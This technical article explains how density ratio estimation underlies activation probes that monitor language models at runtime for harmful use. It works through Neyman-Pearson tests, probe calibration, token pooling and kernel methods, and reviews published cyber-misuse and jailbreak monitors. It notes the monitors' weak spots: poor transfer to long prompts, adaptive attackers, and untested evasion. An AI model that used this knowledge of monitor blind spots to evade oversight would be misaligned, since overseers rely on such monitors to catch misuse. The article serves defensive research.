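# Density Ratio Estimation for Monitoring the Internal Activations of AI Models at Runtime

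## Density ratios and the monitoring of a model's activations

Density ratio estimation is a branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how much more probable an observation is under one distribution than under another. Its methods learn this ratio from samples of both distributions, without first estimating either distribution. Statisticians developed them for tasks such as detecting outliers and correcting models for unrepresentative training data. AI companies now apply closely related methods to the internal computations of large language models to try to detect harmful use while the model is still answering.

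### What a monitor reads, and what it costs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for that token, called an activation, which contains thousands of numbers in a large model. Monitoring work mostly uses the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result. Since the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

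A monitor turns activations into a score while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its designer chooses which layers to read and at which tokens, for instance the last token of the prompt or every token of the answer. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software for running monitors inside the systems that serve models to users, and distinguishes inline from asynchronous monitors. An inline monitor runs as part of text generation and can stop a request, but its calculations delay the next token. An asynchronous monitor works from a queue and adds no delay, but it can only observe. A tripwire, a monitor whose alarm triggers a fixed response, must therefore run inline to cut an answer short. Even then, vLLM, a serving engine that processes many requests in one batch, outputs at least one more token before the request stops.

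Reading activations adds little cost because the model computes them anyway. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation, which can double the cost if it is about as capable as the first. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared such classifiers with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. On requests for help with cyber attacks, their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In an earlier, more modest result from Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

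These savings depend on obtaining activations without extra overhead, an assumption that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) makes explicit. In a working service, the overhead is small. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe of about 350,000 parameters to Beam, a model of roughly 500 billion parameters, and scored every token. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's processors cut throughput by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on an additional processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%.

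At that cost, a company can afford to monitor everything and save expensive review for cases that look suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and eventually people.

### The ratio, worked through on one number

A density describes how a distribution spreads its probability. Observations are common where the density is high, and the area under the curve between two points is the probability of landing between them. Take a target distribution p, such as activations on harmful requests, and a reference distribution q, such as activations on benign ones. The density ratio is

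r(x) = p(x) / q(x).

A ratio of 1 means that x is equally probable under both. The natural logarithm of the ratio, the log ratio, is often easier to work with: positive values favour the target distribution and negative values the reference. Averaging the log ratio over observations from the target gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx,

which measures in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they coincide.

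Suppose an activation were one number instead of thousands. On harmful requests it follows N(2,1), the normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1; on benign requests it follows N(0,1). The normalising constants cancel, leaving

log r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2.

At x = 1, halfway between the means, the log ratio is zero, so the two densities are equal. At x = 3 the log ratio is 4, so the density ratio is e⁴, or about 55. Averaging the log ratio, 2x − 2, over the target, whose mean is 2, gives a KL divergence of 2 nats.

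To make a monitor out of this, someone has to pick a threshold, and two rates describe the result. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that do. Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*, derives how one depends on the other for normal distributions with equal variance, and with the means two standard deviations apart his formula gives these values:

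| False-positive rate | Alarm when x exceeds | Density ratio at that point | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 14 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 65 | 14% |

Researchers often summarise a monitor with a single figure instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example it is 0.92, which makes the monitor look better than the bottom row of the table does. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, and much of it reflects performance at false-positive rates too high for any service to use.

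Real monitors show the same gap. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests about cybersecurity. Its AUROC was slightly higher than those of three language-model classifiers (0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957), but all three did better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%, the range that matters for deployment.

### Why the ratio is the right thing to threshold

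Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that among all tests with a given false-positive rate or a lower one, the test that raises an alarm whenever p(x)/q(x) exceeds a threshold λ has the highest recall, where λ is set to give that rate. No other function of the activation can therefore catch more harm for the same number of false alarms.

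The proof is short. Let A be the set of observations on which the ratio test raises an alarm, and B the corresponding set for any rival whose false-positive rate is no higher. The two tests agree wherever A and B overlap, so only the leftover pieces matter. Every point in A but outside B has p > λq, and every point in B but outside A has p ≤ λq. Because the rival has no more false alarms in total, its leftover piece holds no more of the reference probability than the ratio test's piece does. Writing P and Q for probability under the target and the reference,

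P(A only) ≥ λ·Q(A only) ≥ λ·Q(B only) ≥ P(B only).

The rival policy therefore catches no more harmful cases. The ratio at each point gives the number of harmful cases caught per false alarm, up to a constant factor, so the best policy flags the points with the highest ratios first, until it reaches the limit on false alarms.

Any increasing function of the ratio gives the same tests as the ratio itself. In the example, thresholding x is as good as thresholding 2x − 2 or its exponential. A monitor can therefore be an excellent detector even if its scores are badly wrong as estimates of the ratio, as long as they put activations in the right order.

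The lemma holds under conditions that monitoring rarely meets. Both distributions must be completely specified, and the cases that arrive must come from them. Nobody can write down the density of a language model's activations, so a real monitor thresholds an estimate of the ratio, while the guarantee applies only to the true ratio. The distributions also change, and an attacker who adapts prompts to the defence in effect chooses a new target distribution. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and that their improvements did little against such attackers.

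Neyman and Pearson noted that the best test depends on the alternative. If harmful activations in the example followed N(−2,1) instead of N(2,1), the best test would flag low values, and the 2.33 threshold from the table would catch fewer than one harmful case in 100,000. "Harmful" covers many kinds of request, and a ratio learned for some of them may not work for the rest. The lemma also applies only to comparisons between tests that use the same observation, so a monitor with a perfect ratio for one token can still perform worse than a monitor with a rougher ratio that uses the whole conversation.

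### Three comparisons, three meanings of an alarm

The same arithmetic answers different questions depending on what goes into the numerator and the denominator.

The most direct choice is the density of harmful activations divided by that of benign ones. The cyber-attack probes at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI make this comparison, although their developers describe them as classifiers. An alarm means that the activation fits the harmful training examples better than the benign ones, by at least the margin that the threshold sets. Harm can still be unlikely after an alarm, because Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio by the prior odds. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a ratio of 55 raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 5%. The meaning of an alarm also depends on how the training examples were labelled. Under the policy that Alfano and colleagues used, scanning a network counts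 as harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious, and a probe trained on a different policy would detect something different.

A developer can compare current traffic with trusted traffic without examples of harm. The numerator is the density of recent activations, and the denominator is the density of activations from a period the developer trusts. A high ratio for an activation means that similar activations are more common now than in the trusted period. The cause could be a new kind of attack, but it could also be a new customer or more users pasting in very long documents. Anomaly detectors omit the target distribution in the numerator and flag any activation that is improbable under the reference distribution in the denominator.

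In either form, unfamiliar does not mean harmful. Neyman and Pearson illustrated this point with an example from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, a group of stars that appear unusually close together in the sky. They argued that however small the probability that chance would group the stars this way, that alone is no evidence of another cause. Every exact value of a continuous measurement has probability zero, so if improbability alone were evidence against chance, every observation would be. An observation is evidence for an alternative only if it is more probable under that alternative, and a comparison with past traffic includes no hypothesis about harm.

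Harmful requests can also look ordinary, which matters at least as much for safety. In one test conversation from Alfano and colleagues, the user asks for a billing ledger to be irrecoverably overwritten and presents this as routine offboarding work. Their probe, trained on labelled examples of harm, flagged the request, but Kimi K3, a language model that judged the text, did not. A comparison with trusted traffic might well have missed it too, since administrators wipe data every day.

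The remaining comparison is between activations before and after a model update. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions and treats the new version's activations as the target. A large ratio means that the model now represents those prompts differently, which may be the intended result of the update or an unwanted side effect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that further training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which an investigator can use to identify the subject. A large ratio is also a reason to retest every other monitor on the model because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

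When monitoring traffic or updates, a developer usually wants to know about a whole population of activations, so the average log ratio over many activations tends to be more useful than any single score. To stop a particular request, however, the developer needs a score for that request.

### Estimating the ratio without the densities

In all of these comparisons, the developer has samples from both distributions but no formula for either. In *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009) argue against estimating each density and dividing. They draw on a principle they credit to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, that density estimation should be avoided where possible because it is often harder than the original problem. Estimating both densities means learning more than the task requires, since different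 pairs of densities can have the same ratio.

Estimating the two densities separately can require learning far more than estimating their ratio directly. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and both distributions are normal with the same covariance. The log ratio is then a linear function of the activation, the same form as a linear probe, and 4,097 numbers specify it. Estimating the densities requires estimating their shared covariance matrix, which contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers.

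Dividing by an estimated quantity can also magnify its error, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori warn in their 2010 review, *Density Ratio Estimation*. At x = 3 in the worked example, p is 0.242 and q is 0.0044. Underestimating q by 0.002 raises the ratio from 55 to about 100, while the same error in p changes it by less than 1%. The problem is worst where the reference density is small, which is where a monitor would raise its alarms.

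Direct methods avoid the division by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart, or by fitting the ratio itself as a function, as KLIEP and least-squares fitting do. The classifier approach dates back at least to a 1998 paper by the statistician Jing Qin. Most of the direct-fitting methods followed between 2007 and 2010, many from Sugiyama and his collaborators in Japan. *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) covers the estimators, their uses and their convergence theory. In the experiments reported in the 2009 survey, direct estimation was more accurate than estimating two densities and dividing, but those experiments predate large language models and so did not test the methods on their activations.

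## Estimating the ratio by training a classifier

A classifier trained to tell target samples from reference samples can also estimate the density ratio after a single correction. Most probes on language models are classifiers of this kind, so they are also density ratio estimators. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) lists logistic regression on hidden activations as one of two common ways to monitor a model, along with prompting a second language model.

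### From the output to the ratio

Pool the two samples and give each observation a label: y = 1 if it came from the target p, y = 0 if it came from the reference q. Let π be the share of the pool with label 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each label at a point x is

P(y = 1 | x) = π p(x) / m(x) and P(y = 0 | x) = (1 − π) q(x) / m(x),

where m(x) = π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x) is the density of the whole pool. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels m(x). If c(x) is the classifier's estimate of P(y = 1 | x), then

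r(x) ≈ [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × [(1 − π) / π].

The ratio is the classifier's odds divided by the class odds in the training set. With 1,000 harmful and 9,000 benign examples, the class odds are 1 to 9, so the classifier's odds are multiplied by 9. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9, which gives a ratio of 81. An output of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1, which is not evidence for either class, because 0.1 is the share of harmful examples in the training set.

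The correction matters because harmful requests are rarer in real traffic than in training data. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a ratio of 81 implies a 7.5% probability of harm, compared with the classifier's raw output of 90%. This calculation assumes that harmful requests still look like the harmful training examples and benign requests like the benign ones.

*A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) extends the same algebra to any number of classes, so a probe with separate outputs for, say, cyber attacks and weapons could estimate the density ratio of each to benign traffic. *BORE* (2021), a paper on optimisation, uses a bounded variant, c(x)/π, which estimates the density of the target relative to the whole pool and can never exceed 1/π. In the example, the estimate is 9 and the maximum is 10.

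This method depends on training pushing c(x) towards the true probability, which the usual loss, cross-entropy, does. Where the true probability of label 1 is η, the expected loss from an output c is −η log c − (1 − η) log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = η. Statisticians call losses with this property proper. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that each proper loss in a broad family corresponds to a loss for fitting the ratio itself, so the two tasks are the same problem with different parameterisations. The method also requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is, as *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) states explicitly, because otherwise the ratio has no finite value there.

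In practice, the easiest mistake is to correct for the wrong class odds. The correction should use the class balance that the loss imposes, which can differ from the balance in the training files. The training set for the cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues contains 233,735 harmful and 807,337 harmless chunks, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a conversation. But their loss gives the two classes equal total weight, so the effective odds are 1 to 1 and no correction is needed. Correcting by the raw counts would inflate every ratio by a factor of about 3.5. The loss also gives user requests and model responses equal weight, so the probe compares distributions whose mix of the two differs from that of real traffic.

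The two classes don't have to be weighted equally. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when positives are very scarce, training on many negatives can work better than training on a balanced set. A probe trained that way needs a large correction. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring AI agents, includes this correction. It estimates the class odds from its calibration data, fits a logistic regression for each step of an agent's run, and multiplies the regression's output by the class odds. A few hundred examples were enough to control false alarms, but its inputs are short sequences of scores, which are much easier to handle than activations with thousands of dimensions.

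### When a linear probe is exact

A logistic probe computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, called the logit, and passes it through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to get a probability. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so taking logarithms in the identity above gives

log r(x) ≈ w·x + b − log[π / (1 − π)].

The weights therefore describe the log ratio, and the class odds only shift the intercept. In the worked example, with harmful activations from N(2,1) and benign ones from N(0,1), the log ratio was 2x − 2. Logistic regression on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 benign draws would learn approximately 2x − 4.2. The intercept is lower by log 9, and subtracting the log class odds, log(1/9), recovers the log ratio.

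A linear probe is exact if the true log ratio is a linear function of the activation. The standard case is two normal distributions with different means, μ₁ for the target and μ₀ for the reference, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The log ratio is then

−½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Both halves contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀).

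The best weights are thus Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the difference between the class means, scaled down in directions where activations vary a lot within each class. If two uncorrelated coordinates each differ by 1 between the classes, but one has variance 1 and the other variance 100, the second gets a hundredth of the first's weight.

Logistic regression searches for these weights directly, without estimating Σ. Linear discriminant analysis estimates the means and the shared covariance Σ and puts them into the formula, which is the parametric estimator in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015). That paper also uses naive Bayes, an approximation that requires less computation because it treats the coordinates as independent and multiplies their separate ratios. If an activation contained the same number twice, naive Bayes would count its log ratio twice. At x = 3 in the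 worked example, where the log ratio is 4, it would report a ratio of about 3,000 instead of 55. Coordinates of real activations are rarely exact copies, but many are correlated.

### Unequal spread adds a quadratic term

If harmful activations are more scattered than benign ones, or scattered in other directions, the covariances differ and xᵀΣ⁻¹x no longer cancels. The log ratio becomes

−½ xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀx + constant,

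which is quadratic discriminant analysis. Suppose that harmful activations follow N(2,4), with twice the standard deviation of the benign N(0,1). The log ratio is now 0.375x² + 0.5x − 1.19. At x = 3 the ratio is about 40. At x = −4 it is about 17, because a value that far out is very rare among benign requests and merely unusual among harmful ones. A linear probe with a positive weight would rate x = −4 as among the safest activations it ever met.

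In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this model to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a language model's safety training) while the language model is generating its answer. They collected hidden states from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, projected them to 64 dimensions, and fitted a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance to each group at each of eight layers. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the benign centre minus the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious centre. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a centre relative to the spread in that direction.

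With squared distances d², as in the main text of the paper, the score is a log ratio in disguise:

d²(benign) − d²(malicious) = 2 log r(x) + constant,

where the constant depends only on the two covariances, so a threshold can absorb it. The implementation described in the appendix takes square roots first, and this breaks the identity. Consider one activation at distances 10 and 9 from the two centres and another at distances 3 and 1. By squared distances the first scores higher, 19 against 8. By plain distances the second does, 2 against 1. The ordering has changed, and with it the guarantee that no other test does better under the fitted model. Square roots may still be the safer choice, since they dampen scores far from both centres, where a normal distribution is least likely to fit. *TrajGuard* includes no comparison of the two.

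Liu and colleagues also fitted the distributions to instructions, whereas the monitor scores the tokens of the reply. They left out harmful replies, which are often unavailable because models refuse to write them. The monitor smooths its scores over tokens and layers, and raises an alarm after three consecutive steps above a threshold. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign validation scores, aiming for at most 0.5% false positives. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the activation score alone raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points on a test set of ordinary prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. When the model itself reviewed each alarm before the answer was cut off, the increase was 1 point. With that review, the average success rate of 12 jailbreak methods fell from 75% to 5%. The activation score is therefore useful here for choosing which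 answers to review, but it produces far too many false positives to stop answers on its own.

A classifier can learn a quadratic term without assuming normal distributions, but the term is large, with about 8.4 million distinct coefficients in 4,096 dimensions. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full matrix with a weighted sum of squared projections onto a limited number of learned directions. The linear probe was trained first and frozen, then quadratic and higher terms were added one at a time, so that a monitor can stop at the linear score when the case is clear. On a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts, many of them adversarial, the polynomials improved accuracy over linear probes by up to 10%, with the largest gains limited to particular categories of harm on certain models. Computing the higher terms only for uncertain prompts performed about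 as well as computing them for all prompts, and took only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

### From token scores to one score per conversation

A probe can produce a score at every token, but deciding whether to stop or review a conversation requires a single number. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, compares six ways to get that number. In the table, s is the linear score of a token.

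| Pooling rule | Score of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of s over all tokens |
| Last token | s at the final token |
| Maximum | Highest s at any token |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average of s over 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Average of s with weights proportional to e^(s/5) |
| Attention | Average of one linear score, with weights from a second linear score |

Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context spread over many tokens. Probes that used only the last token consistently performed badly. Attention pooling can also fail. In one request that mentioned a jammer, the word "jammer" received a high-stakes score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the request as low-stakes.

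Pooling changes what the score means. If tokens were independent, the log ratio of a conversation would be the sum of its token log ratios. Ten tokens with a log ratio of 0.5 each would sum to 5, a ratio of about 150, and a hundred would sum to 50. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. But summing would overstate the evidence, because each activation already includes information from earlier tokens, which the sum would count again.

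The maximum has a different problem, which is that a high value is weaker evidence in a long conversation than in a short one. If each benign token has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tokens passes is 63%. Correlation between neighbouring tokens would reduce this figure but not remove the effect of length. The median session in the data of Alfano and colleagues has about 19,000 tokens.

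A developer can partly fix this by pooling the scores first and then fitting the classifier to labels for whole conversations. The output then estimates the probability that a conversation is harmful, and the corrected odds estimate a density ratio for whole conversations. However, the pooling rule limits which ratios the classifier can represent. For instance, mean pooling with a linear probe gives a ratio for the average activation and discards the order of the tokens.

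The labels also determine which ratio the probe learns. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or a single label for each session. At one learning rate, chunk labels gave a partial AUROC of 0.900 for finding harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for session labels. (Partial AUROC here covers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5.) Session labels were slightly better for finding harmful sessions, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. A probe trained on session labels learns how typical a token is of a harmful session, even though many tokens in such a session are harmless.

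Even with chunk labels, the final probe's logit does not estimate the log ratio for a token drawn at random, because its loss gives the most weight to the tokens in each chunk that currently score highest. The loss is adapted from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a system that screens traffic with classifiers that use little compute before passing some of it to ones that use more. This weighting suits a monitor that raises an alarm based on the highest score, since it trains the probe to lower the highest token score in a benign chunk.

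Pooling across layers can also count the same evidence twice. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe at every layer to predict whether a statement or answer is false, then averaged the logits. Adding logits multiplies the ratios, which is correct for independent evidence, but the layers of one network are far from independent. This hardly mattered for ranking. In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average beat a single selected layer, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. Weights fitted to account for the correlations changed the result by at most 0.72 points in either direction.

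### How well two such probes work

Current practice ranges from the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, trained on a small synthetic dataset, to the cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues, trained on a very large collection of realistic sessions.

| | High-stakes probe | Cyber-misuse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | Llama-3.3-70B | Beam, about 500 billion parameters |
| Activations | 8,192 numbers, from layer 31 of 80 | 5,120 numbers, from layer 26 |
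| Training data | About 8,000 synthetic messages | 1.04 million chunks from 52,387 conversations |
| Test data | Six outside datasets, each half high-stakes | 6,282 held-out sessions, 2,828 of them with harm |
| Ranking | AUROC 0.916 | Partial AUROC 0.950 |
| Recall at about 1% false positives | 43% | 80% |
| Best language-model classifier at about 1% | 55% | 73% |

The columns measure different tasks. "High-stakes" means an interaction could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice, and most such requests are legitimate. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages that people in those situations might send, varying the tone, language, length and style. They discarded ambiguous messages and tried to remove giveaway words, but a classifier that only counted words still reached 88.9% accuracy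 on the training data. Their probe also sometimes relied on single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message with the word "emergency" removed.

For comparison, McKenzie and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters for the same task. The probe performed about as well as the medium-sized models. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, with a mean AUROC that the paper gives as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. But it needs about 140 billion operations per token, while the attention probe needs about 16,000 once the monitored model has computed the activations. A recall of 43% at 1% false positives is too low for a monitor that blocks users directly, and they recommend the probe as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20–40% may be acceptable.

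The more elaborate cyber-misuse probe compresses each activation to 64 features and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Most of the training sessions come from deployment and from an automated attacker that tries to get an AI agent to do harmful work. A language model labelled the chunks of each session by answering a fixed series of policy questions. With thresholds set to flag 5% of benign validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, the best of three language-model classifiers. It also flagged more benign chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%, so part of the difference comes from a more permissive threshold. Its lead is much smaller for whole sessions, at 94.1% against 92.6%, so its main strength is in showing where in a session the harm occurs.

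These results favour the probe because it trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while the language models received only a prompt describing the policy. The probe's advantage shrinks or reverses on data from other sources. Among 3,217 benign coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting, and none of the three language models flagged more than 0.09%, though they judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The probe did better on recorded attacks that had already beaten Beam's safeguards, reducing the share of attack attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the experiment does not measure how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

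### Good ranking with a wrong ratio

The AUROCs above measure only ranking, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves them unchanged. Tripling every log ratio in the worked example would turn the ratio of 55 at x = 3 into about 160,000, but the AUROC would stay at 0.92.

Several ordinary features of training distort a probe's estimated log ratios, though they can leave its ranking of inputs nearly unchanged. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, pulls the log ratios towards zero. When the classes are almost perfectly separable, training pushes the log ratios away from zero and can increase the weights without limit. Class weights shift all the scores by a constant, and correlated evidence from several layers or tokens makes the scores too extreme.

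McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in their own probes. When they checked calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, the probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. The error varied between datasets and was particularly large for messages about mental health. No single correction for class odds could fix it, because that correction shifts every log ratio by the same amount. Their two-stage monitor therefore treated the cases closest to the median score as the least certain, since an output of 0.5 did not reliably mark the point of greatest uncertainty.

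A probe can also be well calibrated but rank requests no better than chance. For example, a probe that outputs 0.1 for every request is perfectly calibrated on a set with 1,000 harmful and 9,000 benign examples, but its AUROC is 0.5. A useful ratio needs both good calibration and good ranking.

Whether a wrong scale matters depends on how the score is used. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds directly on raw logits, using the scores of benign validation sessions, so only the order of the scores matters. Adding scores from several probes or comparing them across models requires a common scale, which recalibration on held-out examples can often restore. Guo and colleagues, for example, fit a logistic regression to their averaged logit. Converting a score into a probability of harm is the use most sensitive to scale. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe whose log ratios are three times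 too large would raise the estimated probability of harm at x = 3 from the correct 5% to more than 99%.

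## Fitting the ratio directly: KLIEP, least squares and related methods

A classifier estimates a probability, which must then be converted into a ratio. Another family of methods adjusts the parameters of a formula for the ratio itself to fit the two samples. Ordinary curve fitting won't work because the samples don't include values of the true ratio. These methods instead use the identity p(x) = r(x)q(x), where p is the target density, q is the reference density and r is their ratio. It means that averaging a quantity over the target gives the same result as averaging it over the reference with weights r(x).

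Most of the classical methods share one model of the ratio,

r̂(x) = a₁K(x, c₁) + … + a_bK(x, c_b), with K(x, c) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²).

K is the Gaussian kernel, a bump of height 1 centred on c, and σ sets its width. The centres are usually up to 100 points drawn at random from the target sample, because the ratio tends to be large there and has to be fitted in the most detail. The methods differ in how they choose the coefficients a.

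### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, introduced the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, or KLIEP ("importance" is another name for the density ratio). If r̂ is right, r̂(x)q(x) equals p(x). KLIEP therefore minimises the KL divergence between the two:

KL(p‖r̂q) = KL(p‖q) − E_p[log r̂(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on the coefficients, so KLIEP maximises the mean log ratio over the target samples. Without a constraint, this mean has no maximum, because doubling every coefficient always adds log 2. Since r̂q has to be a density, KLIEP requires the mean of r̂ over the reference samples to equal 1. It also requires every coefficient to be zero or positive, which prevents negative ratios.

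In a simple case, two boxes replace the bumps, so the estimated ratio is a constant a_A in region A and a constant a_B in region B. Suppose region A contains 30% of the target sample and 5% of the reference sample, and region B contains the rest. KLIEP maximises 0.3 log a_A + 0.7 log a_B subject to 0.05a_A + 0.95a_B = 1. The solution is a_A = 0.30/0.05 = 6 and a_B = 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74, the same ratios we would get by counting the points in each region and dividing the target fraction by the reference fraction.

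Overlapping bumps have no such formula, so the algorithm takes a small step that raises the objective, adjusts the coefficients to satisfy the constraints, and repeats. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a local optimum. Many coefficients end up at zero, which makes scoring faster. To choose the width σ, Sugiyama and colleagues fit the model on part of the target sample and keep the value with the highest mean log ratio on the rest. The fit uses the reference samples only to compute the mean of each kernel, so a very large reference sample adds little computation. This suits monitoring, where benign traffic is plentiful.

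KLIEP also works with other models of the ratio. *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation* (2013) uses a log-linear model, which takes the exponential of a weighted sum of features and divides it by its mean over the reference sample. The resulting ratio is positive and averages to 1 over that sample by construction. If the features are the entries of the activation vector, the log ratio is linear in the activation, so the model has the same form as a linear probe but is trained with a different loss.

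### Least squares: LSIF and uLSIF

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimise the squared error between the model and the true ratio, averaged over the reference distribution. Expanding the square gives

½E_q[(r̂ − r)²] = ½E_q[r̂²] − E_q[r̂r] + constant = ½E_q[r̂²] − E_p[r̂] + constant.

The loss no longer contains the true ratio, and we can estimate both remaining averages from samples. For the kernel model, the loss becomes ½aᵀHa − hᵀa. Each entry of the matrix H is the product of two kernels averaged over the reference samples, and each entry of the vector h is one kernel averaged over the target samples.

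Their first version, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), keeps the coefficients non-negative and penalises their sum. An efficient algorithm can trace its solution for every strength of the penalty, but numerical errors build up along the way. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the non-negativity condition and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero leaves a system of linear equations,

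(H + λI)a = h,

and uLSIF then replaces any negative coefficient with zero.

With two kernels this takes a few lines. Let H = [[0.5, 0.1], [0.1, 0.4]], h = (0.6, 0.2) and λ = 0.1. Adding λ to the diagonal gives [[0.6, 0.1], [0.1, 0.5]], whose determinant is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29. Then

a₁ = (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.29 = 0.28 / 0.29 ≈ 0.97,

a₂ = (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.29 = 0.06 / 0.29 ≈ 0.21.

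If each kernel has the value 0.1 at the other's centre, the estimated ratio is 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.99 at the first centre and 0.10 + 0.21 ≈ 0.30 at the second. Without the penalty, the estimates would be 1.18 and 0.33.

The penalty pulls ratios towards zero, and the effect can be strongest in the regions that matter most for monitoring. In the example with two boxes, H is diagonal and each coefficient is the target share divided by the sum of the reference share and λ. With λ = 0.1, the ratio in region B falls only from 0.74 to 0.67, but the ratio in region A falls from 6 to 0.30/0.15 = 2 because λ is larger than the region's reference share. The mean ratio over the reference sample is now 0.73, and uLSIF does not require it to be 1. Region A still has the higher ratio, but a probability of harm calculated from that ratio would be much too low.

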